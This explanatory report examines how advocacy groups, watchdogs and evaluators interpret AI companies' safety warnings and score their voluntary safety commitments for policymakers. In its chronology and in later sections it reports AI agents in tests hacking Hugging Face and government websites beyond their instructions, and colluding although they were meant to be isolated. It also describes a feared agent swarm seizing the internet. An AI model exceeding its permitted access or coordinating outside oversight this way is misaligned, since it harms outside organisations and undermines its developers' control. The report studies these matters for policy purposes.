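# Civil society organisations as intermediaries between AI developers' safety statements and policymakers

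## Who stands between AI developers and lawmakers, and what do they carry?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build AI systems that lawmakers in many countries are trying to regulate. Much of what lawmakers know about the dangers of these systems comes from the companies themselves, which publish safety plans and test results, sign pledges, disclose accidents and issue warnings. All of these are *safety statements*, a term that covers anything a developer says publicly about the risks of its AI or how it handles them. Few legislators can check these statements. Civil society organisations, meaning non-profits that are formally independent of government and business, have taken on part of that job. They read the statements, dispute some and amplify others, and take the results to lawmakers with a request for a bill, a hearing or more disclosure. They act as intermediaries, carrying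 information and demands between developers and lawmakers and altering both by selecting, checking, explaining or framing them.

Civil society organisations have a role here because developers know things about their models that lawmakers don't. Developers know what data they used to train a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they leave much of this undisclosed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some of this secrecy has legitimate reasons, including protecting intellectual property and keeping the models secure. Whatever the reason, a legislative aide can try out the released product, but only the company has the records that matter for a bill, such as how the model behaved before safeguards were added, how hard the testers pushed it and which results the company left out. *The California Report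 on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also attributes this gap to companies' internal research on the effects of their products, and adds that competition may discourage them from sharing more.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a profession of outside auditors who would verify developers' safety claims through "deep, secure access to non-public information", as auditors do in many other industries. One reason it gives is that the public would then not have to rely on governments alone for expertise. While there are still few such auditors, civil society groups do some of the same work with far less access, mostly by reading what the companies choose to publish.

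### What developers publish

Developers' safety statements come in several kinds. A safety framework is a developer's published plan that names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. A system card describes the safety tests run on a particular model and their results. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 (2023), for example, described what testers found when they tried to get advice on weapons from the model. Developers also disclose incidents in which something went wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Executives also issue warnings. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction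 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The fifth kind is the voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023, companies agreed to eight things, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by insiders and outsiders, protection of unreleased models against theft, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and a public report on every significant new model. These promises are limited in several ways. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those more powerful overall than the company's current best. The companies promised to publish dangerous-capability results only to the extent that publication is responsible, and to engage with civil society "as appropriate". The text contains no penalty and names no one to check compliance. The companies intended the promises to hold until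 regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

The law now requires some safety disclosures. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties in January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess those models' risks and report serious incidents to regulators. Pledges and executives' warnings remain voluntary, and public accounts of incidents largely do too, because reports to regulators need not be made public.

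A legal duty to publish does not guarantee that the published text is true or complete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10% for its risk culture because the only evidence of one in its policy was a plan to update its measures over time. Such a score measures what the company wrote, and outside readers usually cannot tell whether its conduct is better or much worse.

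### Who reads it

The organisations differ in what they do all day, and the differences affect what reaches a lawmaker's desk.

AI safety advocates draft bills, recruit sponsors and argue for rules on the most capable models. They include Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 as a high-school student; the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the non-profit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI; and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies in Washington. These groups tend to take companies' warnings about severe risk seriously and ask why the law does not reflect them.

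Watchdog groups check whether companies do what they said they would. The Midas Project compares AI companies' conduct with their published promises. The Tech Oversight Project watches the large technology companies more broadly, including their political spending. Its director, Sacha Haworth, told *WIRED* that an industry-backed election fund had set out to "intimidate" lawmakers into keeping quiet on AI safety. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reprints the remarks.

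Consumer, child-safety and rights groups came to AI from older causes. Public Citizen has campaigned on corporate power since the 1970s; Common Sense Media rates films, apps and now chatbots for parents; and the AI Now Institute studies how AI concentrates power in a few firms. These groups are more likely to ask about a child's conversation with a chatbot, or a worker's job, than about a model that could help build a weapon. Companies' safety frameworks mostly cover catastrophic risks, so they may contain little that these groups want to know.

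Independent evaluators test models or investigate incidents themselves, usually with access that the developer grants. The best known is METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It can produce evidence that the other groups rarely can, but it depends on the companies' cooperation. METR also has views on policy. When companies made new safety pledges in Seoul in 2024, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, called for international agreement on "red lines" that AI development should not cross.

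Non-profit status alone does not distinguish these organisations from the industry's own bodies. Trade associations such as TechNet are also non-profits, but their members are companies, which pay them dues. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, publishes technical work on safety but answers to the firms it writes about. Company-funded campaigns can look even more like civil society. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates), receives money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, from the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), reports that the network also has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which can run advertisements on issues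 without disclosing its donors.

Public First is harder to classify. It is an election fund that campaigns for stricter AI rules, and part of its money comes from Anthropic, a company those rules would bind. Its co-founder Brad Carson has also led the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, so a lawmaker may hear from two organisations with a leader in common. It is better to classify such organisations by who funds them and who makes their decisions, which can differ even when two organisations want the same bill.

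### Three ideas from political science

The first idea treats regulation as a relationship among three parties. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) places an intermediary between the regulator and the target, the company whose behaviour the regulator wants to change. Regulators use intermediaries because they lack field staff, expertise, independence or public legitimacy. A food agency, for example, can have private auditors inspect imports that its own inspectors would never reach. The arrangement can also be tacit, as when a regulator makes companies disclose information, expecting activists to use it against them. The model focuses on what happens once a rule exists, but AI groups did much of their early work before there was one. *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries* (Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic, 2019) extends the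 model to the stage at which rules are still being made and to actors without any official mandate, including advocacy groups and think tanks, so it covers most of the AI groups.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) introduced the idea of "fire alarm" oversight, one of two ways the US Congress can keep watch on government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress holds hearings, reads documents and commissions its own studies. In fire alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, then waits for them to complain. As *Introduction to the American Political Process* (Magazinnik) explains the argument, legislators prefer fire alarms because outsiders spend the time and money on monitoring, while members of Congress look only into matters their constituents care about and can claim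 credit for the remedy. The analogy fits AI only loosely, because AI companies, unlike agencies, do not act on authority that Congress gave them. Under a voluntary commitment, the company also controls most of the information that would set off the alarm. Groups have their own reasons to raise some alarms and not others, and legislators who cannot check a company's claims may be no better able to check a group's.

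*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbying subsidises the work of legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. Legislators care about several issues and have too little time and staff for all of them. When a group supplies research, political intelligence and labour on one issue, legislators can make progress on it with less effort, so they work on it more, even though their preferences haven't changed. On this account, it makes sense that lobbyists spend most of their time on allies, which would be hard to explain if they aimed to buy votes or change minds. It also makes sense that legislators regularly invite think tanks and public interest groups that have no campaign money to offer.

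Of the three, this account probably fits the AI safety advocates best. A small group that can explain a system card, draft a definition or find a witness offers what an overstretched office lacks. The group's influence is hard to measure from roll-call votes, because an ally would have voted the same way without the help. Any effect would mostly be on which bills get written and how well.

### Chronology, 2023–2026

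- **July 2023.** Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, make the White House commitments. Eight more join in September.

- **May 2024.** At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere promise to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they cannot sufficiently mitigate. They may withhold information that is too risky or commercially sensitive, Computer Weekly reported, though they should give more detail to "trusted actors" such as governments. Advocacy groups and watchdogs have no such entitlement. There was already reason to doubt the pledges: *Politico* had reported in April that three of the four developers that had promised Britain's AI Safety Institute access to models before release had yet to provide it.

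- **September and December 2025.** California and then New York enact the first binding state laws aimed at the safety of frontier models. Their main authors are the state legislators Scott Wiener and Alex Bores.

- **July to September 2026.** During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face discloses the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traces it to its own agents. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, finds that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 30 July, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic discloses that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to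 April. In September OpenAI discloses that its agents had also probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

- **3 November 2026.** Democrats win control of Congress in midterm elections in which, as Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported, anger over data centres helped decide key races. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's spending at more than $63 million and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, Wiener among them, against 41 of Leading the Future's 48, many of whom were running in safe seats. Bores had lost his primary in June after Leading the Future put $8 million into defeating him and Public First spent $15 million on his behalf.

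## How do groups interpret a company's warning about its own technology?

A company that calls its own product dangerous puts advocacy groups in an awkward position. Many of them have argued the same thing for years, and the company's agreement helps them with lawmakers. But the company has business reasons for what it says, and it holds most of the evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic issued several such warnings in about two weeks, and safety advocates, market analysts and others disagreed about what the companies were doing.

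### The warnings of September 2026

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. He made a fairly modest claim about the danger, writing that AI agents could now do some research tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. He said this was not yet recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors on their own, but it showed where the technology was heading. He asked Congress to pass mandatory rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting before it adjourned in December. The rules would bind only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. Developers would also have to monitor their models for misalignment (pursuing a goal in ways that violate what people intended)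 and notify any organisation whose systems a model had broken into. Lehane also endorsed four California bills and proposed that the leading labs write voluntary standards in the meantime.

Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. His second was that in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

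His plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and governments should require its rivals to do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing did not mean halting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

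Altman and Amodei both addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, as Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reported, while Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked governments for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was not persuaded. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

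### Four readings

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation took the warnings as testimony from the people best placed to know. In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026) pointed out that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning only days before the two chief executives spoke. He wrote that with insiders now saying what outsiders had long said, it was "increasingly difficult to argue that the questions on how to regulate AI can wait". The best argument for his reading is that company staff see trouble before anyone else can, because, on his account, the most dangerous models are the ones companies are still training and testing internally.

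Carson trusted the companies' warnings but did not want to leave the remedy to them. He wanted the law to require companies to report incidents during internal training and testing, preserve the logs, and meet binding standards for high-risk internal tests. He also wanted guaranteed access for auditors working alongside government examiners. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had been able to investigate the Hugging Face attack only at OpenAI's discretion and on its timetable. A lawmaker might still discount Carson's trust in the warnings because his election fund, Public First, takes money from Anthropic. But he was asking Congress to require Anthropic to do what it had so far done only voluntarily.

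Other observers asked what the companies stood to gain. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* noted that both were preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quoted Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the market research firm PitchBook, who said the companies were "creating a wall or a moat within this sector" and using safety as the reason. He argued that investors, chipmakers and cloud companies prefer whichever lab looks like the safest bet, which leaves smaller competitors short of money and computing power.

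Regulation could have the same effect, since a large company can absorb the cost of audits and reports more easily than a small one. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House said the companies wanted rules that would protect their dominance. Chinese state media made a similar accusation. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times calling Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI through "regulatory monopolies". Even before these warnings, Mozilla's head of public policy, Linda Griffin (2023), in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, saw the industry's early efforts at self-regulation as attempts to monopolise markets.

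The rule-writing argument is weaker than it looks for start-ups, because Lehane explicitly proposed exempting them. It's stronger for companies just below the frontier, and strongest on who does the checking. Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing models. He observed in the Los Angeles Times report that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that office. They planned to set their own terms for audits and choose the evaluators. Stosz now works at Transluce, a non-profit evaluator that has tested models for these companies, so he has a stake in how such arrangements turn out, though his criticism doesn't obviously serve that interest.

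The investor argument is harder to test. A company that calls its models dangerous can frighten investors, or impress them by implying that the models are powerful, and an analyst can explain either result with the same motive.

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now at the UC Berkeley Risk & Security Lab, saw the warning as a diversion. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she said in the same report, while today's risks get less attention. She gave the example of military AI systems that already kill people, and said the companies were more comfortable discussing future threats than data centres, surveillance or warfare. Lawmakers have limited time, so a hearing on runaway AI may well displace one on police use of facial recognition. Lehane's September statement leaves out surveillance, military use and data centres. In November, Kate Brennan of the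 AI Now Institute made a related complaint about his proposals for the 2028 election, arguing that they promoted wider use of AI without doing enough to stop technology companies from keeping most of the gains, according to Jolyen (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*.

Shoker included uncontrolled hacking among the topics the companies would rather avoid, but Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Lehane also endorsed a bill on chatbots for children, which concerns a present harm.

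A fourth set of critics thought the companies had admitted to a danger that called for a much stronger response than the one they proposed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads an AI safety advocacy group, called the talk "a way to sort of dissipate and redirect this political will" that had built up, and asked the companies simply not to do "the thing that's going to get us all killed", the Los Angeles Times reported. Taking the companies at their word, these critics argue that if a misbehaving swarm might be able to seize the internet within a year, and nobody yet knows how to prevent the misbehaviour, then continuing to build more capable agents is very hard to justify, even with evaluators inside the companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate".

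Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. Money is also an obstacle. Roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and US labs fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, rejected this defence at the Security Council. "The race is not a law of nature; it is the product of choices," he said, adding that the companies had made those choices, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

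These readings overlap more than their proponents' tone suggests. Carson and Kokotajlo both believe the danger is real but disagree about what to do. Rolfes and Shoker are discussing motive. A company can have a selfish motive for saying something true, so pointing out the motive doesn't settle whether the warning is right. It should, however, affect how strongly the warning counts as evidence.

### When to believe an interested speaker

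*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents an economic model of "cheap talk", meaning statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that the listener can't verify. In this model, the listener can still learn something if the two want roughly similar outcomes.

Their main example can be adapted to a company's warning. Suppose the severity of a danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows the value. The lawmaker wants rules exactly as strict as the danger is severe. The company wants them stricter by 0.1, perhaps because they would burden its rivals. If the lawmaker believed any exact figure, the company would inflate it, so exact figures can't be credible. At best the company can credibly send two messages, "mild" for anything below 0.3 and "severe" for anything above. The lawmaker then sets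 the strictness at the middle of the relevant range, 0.15 or 0.65. The boundary is at 0.3 because at that severity the company would like a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Once the gap between what the two want reaches 0.25, the company's words carry no information.

The direction of the gap also matters. If the company wanted rules *laxer* by 0.1, the boundary would move to 0.7, and "severe" would mean that the danger really was near the top of the scale. Much of the dispute between Carson and Rolfes is about which direction the gap runs. Carson thinks the companies would rather not be regulated, so a warning from them is strong evidence of danger. Rolfes thinks they expect to profit from being seen as cautious, in which case they would warn about much smaller dangers too.

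Costly signals are a way around the problem. These are actions that would be against a company's interests if it didn't believe its own warning, such as giving up revenue, so the listener can learn more from them than from the words. The action has to be worse for an insincere company than for a sincere one. An expensive advertising campaign about safety doesn't qualify, because it would benefit a company that was making the danger up just as much.

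The following figures are invented to show how much evidence a warning and an independent check on it might each provide. A lawmaker thinks there is a 10% chance that a serious danger is real. The company would warn 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings bring the company some benefit either way. An independent evaluator then investigates, confirming a real danger 80% of the time and wrongly confirming a false one 20% of the time. The results for 1,000 such situations are as follows.

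| What the lawmaker has heard | Danger real | Danger not real | Chance it is real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The company warns | 90 | 540 | about 14% |
| A group repeats the warning | 90 | 540 | about 14% |
| The company warns and the evaluator confirms | 72 | 108 | 40% |
| The company warns and the evaluator does not confirm | 18 | 432 | 4% |

The company's warning barely changes the estimate because the company would probably have issued it whether or not it was true. A group that repeats the warning adds no evidence, since it would repeat a false one just as readily, and the figure would still be 14% if ten groups repeated it. Their repetition may get the lawmaker's attention, which can matter a lot in politics. The independent check does provide evidence, partly because it could have contradicted the warning.

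If warning hurt the company so much that it warned only 10% of the time when there was no danger, the warning alone would raise the estimate to 50%. That is higher than the estimate from a warning that does the company little harm, combined with the check. These estimates assume that the evaluator's mistakes are independent of the company's. An evaluator who sees only what the company chooses to show may repeat the company's mistakes, in which case the 40% estimate is too high.

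### Tests for telling the readings apart

Lawmakers can't see a company's motive for issuing a warning, but they can look at what else the company does. Some conduct fits one interpretation of the warning much better than another.

One test is whether the company backs a binding version of its own proposal. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, submit to a shared auditor, or pause because the law requires it. OpenAI's promise to slow or stop when it can't safeguard a system is at the voluntary end of this scale. Lehane asked for mandatory federal rules but named no federal bill. He did name four California bills, but the legislature had already passed them. His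 support came too late to help with the hardest part, though it may have mattered to the governor, who signed two of the bills that week.

Anthropic does somewhat better here, but only from November, when Amodei outlined legislation with embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to thezvi, he also opposed broad preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. An outline is still easier to support than a bill with penalties, and a better test will come when Congress has a bill that would slow Anthropic down.

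Another test of a warning is whether the company sacrifices anything to act on it. OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which is expensive and hard to explain as pure marketing. But it paused after its agents had caused a series of incidents, so it may have been responding to pressure as much as to its own fears. It also kept some damaging facts to itself. The Business Times reported that, for weeks before the story came out, OpenAI officials had known that its agents had hijacked a German website. A company that was simply reporting what it knew would probably have mentioned that. Anthropic makes a real sacrifice of secrecy by offering employee-like access, although it can withdraw the offer. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but that is the company's own account.

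It also matters whether anyone outside the companies has checked a claim. Outside groups have examined the claim that agents can act out of control. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hacked US and Australian government websites. For the claim that AI is now speeding up its own development, Amodei cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's own publications, so a lawmaker should treat it more like the 14% in the example than the 40%.

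Comparing the warning with the company's other political activity also helps. In March 2025, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described the top AI companies as having moved from "begging for regulation" to talk of growth and beating China. In May 2026, Lehane was still describing companies' need for light regulation, as paraphrased in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026). By September he wanted mandatory rules, and OpenAI was trying to toughen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Lehane attributed the change on the state bills to a recent jump in capabilities. That's possible, and an honest company should change its mind when the evidence changes, but his explanation is harder to reconcile with political spending that same month. Super PACs backed by OpenAI's president were spending heavily for a national framework that would override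 state rules, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. He is one donor, not the company, but the two efforts conflict, which fits the rule-writing reading better than the testimony one. Anthropic's record is steadier, and a spokesperson pointed out that it had called for regulation for several years. Its view on slowing down did change, since in 2023 Amodei thought the idea made little sense.

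A company's response to rules on harms its business already causes is the relevant evidence for judging the diversion reading. OpenAI's record is mixed. It backed the California bill on children's chatbots, yet in November Lehane compared support for a moratorium on data centres to the 2002 vote for war in Iraq, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*. A moratorium would directly limit OpenAI's computing power, so the company has a reason to oppose it whether or not its warnings are sincere. OpenAI's opposition makes Shoker's reading plausible for data centres, but it doesn't show that the company designed its warnings to distract from them.

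The case for a halt depends on how large the danger is, what researchers could do with the extra time and whether China would stop too. The companies' sincerity can't settle it, and Kokotajlo could be right even if Amodei is sincere. The companies' conduct does matter to the question of who would decide to stop. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would stop when the risk became unacceptable, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, which leaves the judgement to the company in both cases.

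## How do groups score companies on their safety promises?

A promise is easier to check than a warning because it commits the company to doing something. But most safety promises are so loosely worded that anyone scoring them must first decide what would count as keeping them. Several groups have done this, and they publish the results as percentages, letter grades or rankings. The scores are a good record of what companies will commit to and explain in public, but much weaker evidence of how safely those companies behave.

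### From one sentence to a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight promises that the first companies to sign up made in 2023. In one sentence of the seventh promise, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children, and managing AI's risks proactively.

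The researchers first split the sentence into yes-or-no questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of its products), advances safety research, and takes steps to advance privacy and protect children. They wrote no question for the fifth promise, on managing risks, perhaps because almost any action would count as keeping it.

Then they decided what public evidence would justify a yes. To get a yes on the question about trust and safety teams, a company had to say it had such a team, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

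For evidence, they read what each company had published up to the end of 2024, including blog posts, research papers, policies and system cards, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought it was fairer for each company to control its own score by deciding what to publish.

Two of the researchers independently graded every company on every question, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Random answers would have matched about half the time, so the scores depended a good deal on judgement even though the questions were yes-or-no.

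OpenAI got three of the four points for this sentence, missing the one for trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection got that point, for building safety assessments into the steps before a launch and letting their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI earned 22 more points on the other commitments, for a total of 25 out of 30, or 83%.

A careful scorer also asks the company for its side. When *MIT Technology Review* examined the same commitments in 2024, it wrote to the seven original signatories, and six replied. A reply can correct a mistake or reveal something the company never published, but it is also another unchecked claim. Finally, the scorer publishes the reasons along with the scores. Wang and colleagues released all 480 answers with their justifications, so OpenAI or anyone else can dispute the missing point.

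### How the White House signatories did

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. OpenAI and these five companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

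Wang and colleagues also found that companies that signed in July 2023 did better than those that signed in September, and they suspect that the commitments fit the first group's business better. That seems right, since several of the later signatories mostly don't develop their own models, so a promise to protect unreleased models has little relevance to them.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, which are all a thief needs to run a model. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, which must be an error, because only five companies scored above zero and none scored above 67%, so the average could not exceed 21%.) The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34% and half the companies scored zero. This is more surprising, because a company that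 offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

Some of the highest marks mean very little. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them had no model that produces either. Each of those companies automatically received four of the 30 points, as many as Apple earned in total. The scoring also implicitly gives more weight to topics with more questions. Seven questions concern public reporting and only two concern rewards for finding flaws, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much.

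### Three scorecards by advocacy and research groups

The White House study was a one-off study by academics. Three non-profits publish scorecards that they have updated or said they would keep up to date, and each scorecard measures something different.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest scope. Its fourth edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including test results, lawsuits over chatbots, military contracts and lobbying. The institute's staff gather the evidence and send each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered for this edition. Seven outside experts then assign letter grades.

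SaferAI, a research non-profit, assesses only how good the promises themselves are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, for instance as a number of deaths. Each criterion is scored from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

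The Midas Project (2025) asked whether the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the frameworks they promised, and whether those frameworks contained what the commitments required. It released its tracker days after the February 2025 deadline.

| Scorecard | Who grades | Evidence | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Seven outside experts | Public documents, press reports, safety benchmarks, company survey | Anthropic C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C, Meta D+; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral fail |
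| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | SaferAI's researchers | Text of the frameworks only | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%; median 18%, lowest 8% |
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | The group itself | Mainly the published policies | Most signatories fell short on some part of the promise, including Meta, Mistral and xAI |

The scorers agree on some points. None thinks any company does well, and Anthropic and OpenAI lead both ranked lists. Even The Midas Project, in a mostly critical report, credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing the severe risks that experts worry about, such as biological weapons and models that act on their own. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scorecards share material. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence to grade safety frameworks,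 though the institute's own panel decided the scores.

SaferAI scores Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while the index places it well below. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on how it models risks and monitors released products, while Google's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The index also counts other work, such as safety research, where Google is strong. SaferAI's score is therefore more useful to a lawmaker deciding whether a company's framework would be enforceable, and the index is more useful for judging which company is generally more careful.

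The index also includes indicators that measure neither safety nor promises. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The panel includes Sneha Revanur, whose group Encode lobbies for laws that would bind these companies. The institute says it chose panellists without conflicts of interest. That is probably true of financial conflicts, but some panellists have firm views on the policies at stake. This doesn't make the grades wrong, and anyone who reads the method can see it, but a low grade may partly reflect a disagreement about policy.

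### Problems with the method

The most serious problem is still that scorers mostly see what companies write, not what they do. A company that had strict security but disclosed nothing about it would get the same zero for protecting its models as a company with no security. Conversely, Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a system card. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful. Detecting a broken promise usually requires examining one case closely, as with the later complaint over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

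The scorers reply that the silence is itself a fault. Wang and colleagues argue that because the companies made these promises in public, they should show in public how they keep them. Secrecy about security may sometimes be justified, but each security question was satisfied by at least one company, so others could disclose more too. I find this convincing as a complaint about accountability, but it doesn't help a lawmaker who wants to know whether the models are secure.

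The weights are also a matter of judgement, and they can decide which company ranks first. In a scoring sheet from the index's 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave Meta 33% and Anthropic 28% for identifying risks, although Anthropic scored 30% to Meta's 13% on covering risks already known from research. Known risks made up 40% of the score, the search for unknown risks 20%, and modelling how a risk would turn into harm, where Meta did well, the other 40%. If known risks had counted for 60% and modelling for 20%, Anthropic would have led by about 26% to 22%, and neither set of weights is obviously the right one.

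SaferAI publishes its weights and its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can disagree in detail. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which scored companies against British government guidance, went further and published a spreadsheet where readers can enter different scores and see how the totals change. Readers can't recalculate the 2026 index's results this way, because it has no fixed weights within a subject and each expert's grades are confidential. Its letter grades are also less reliable than they look, since the report gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

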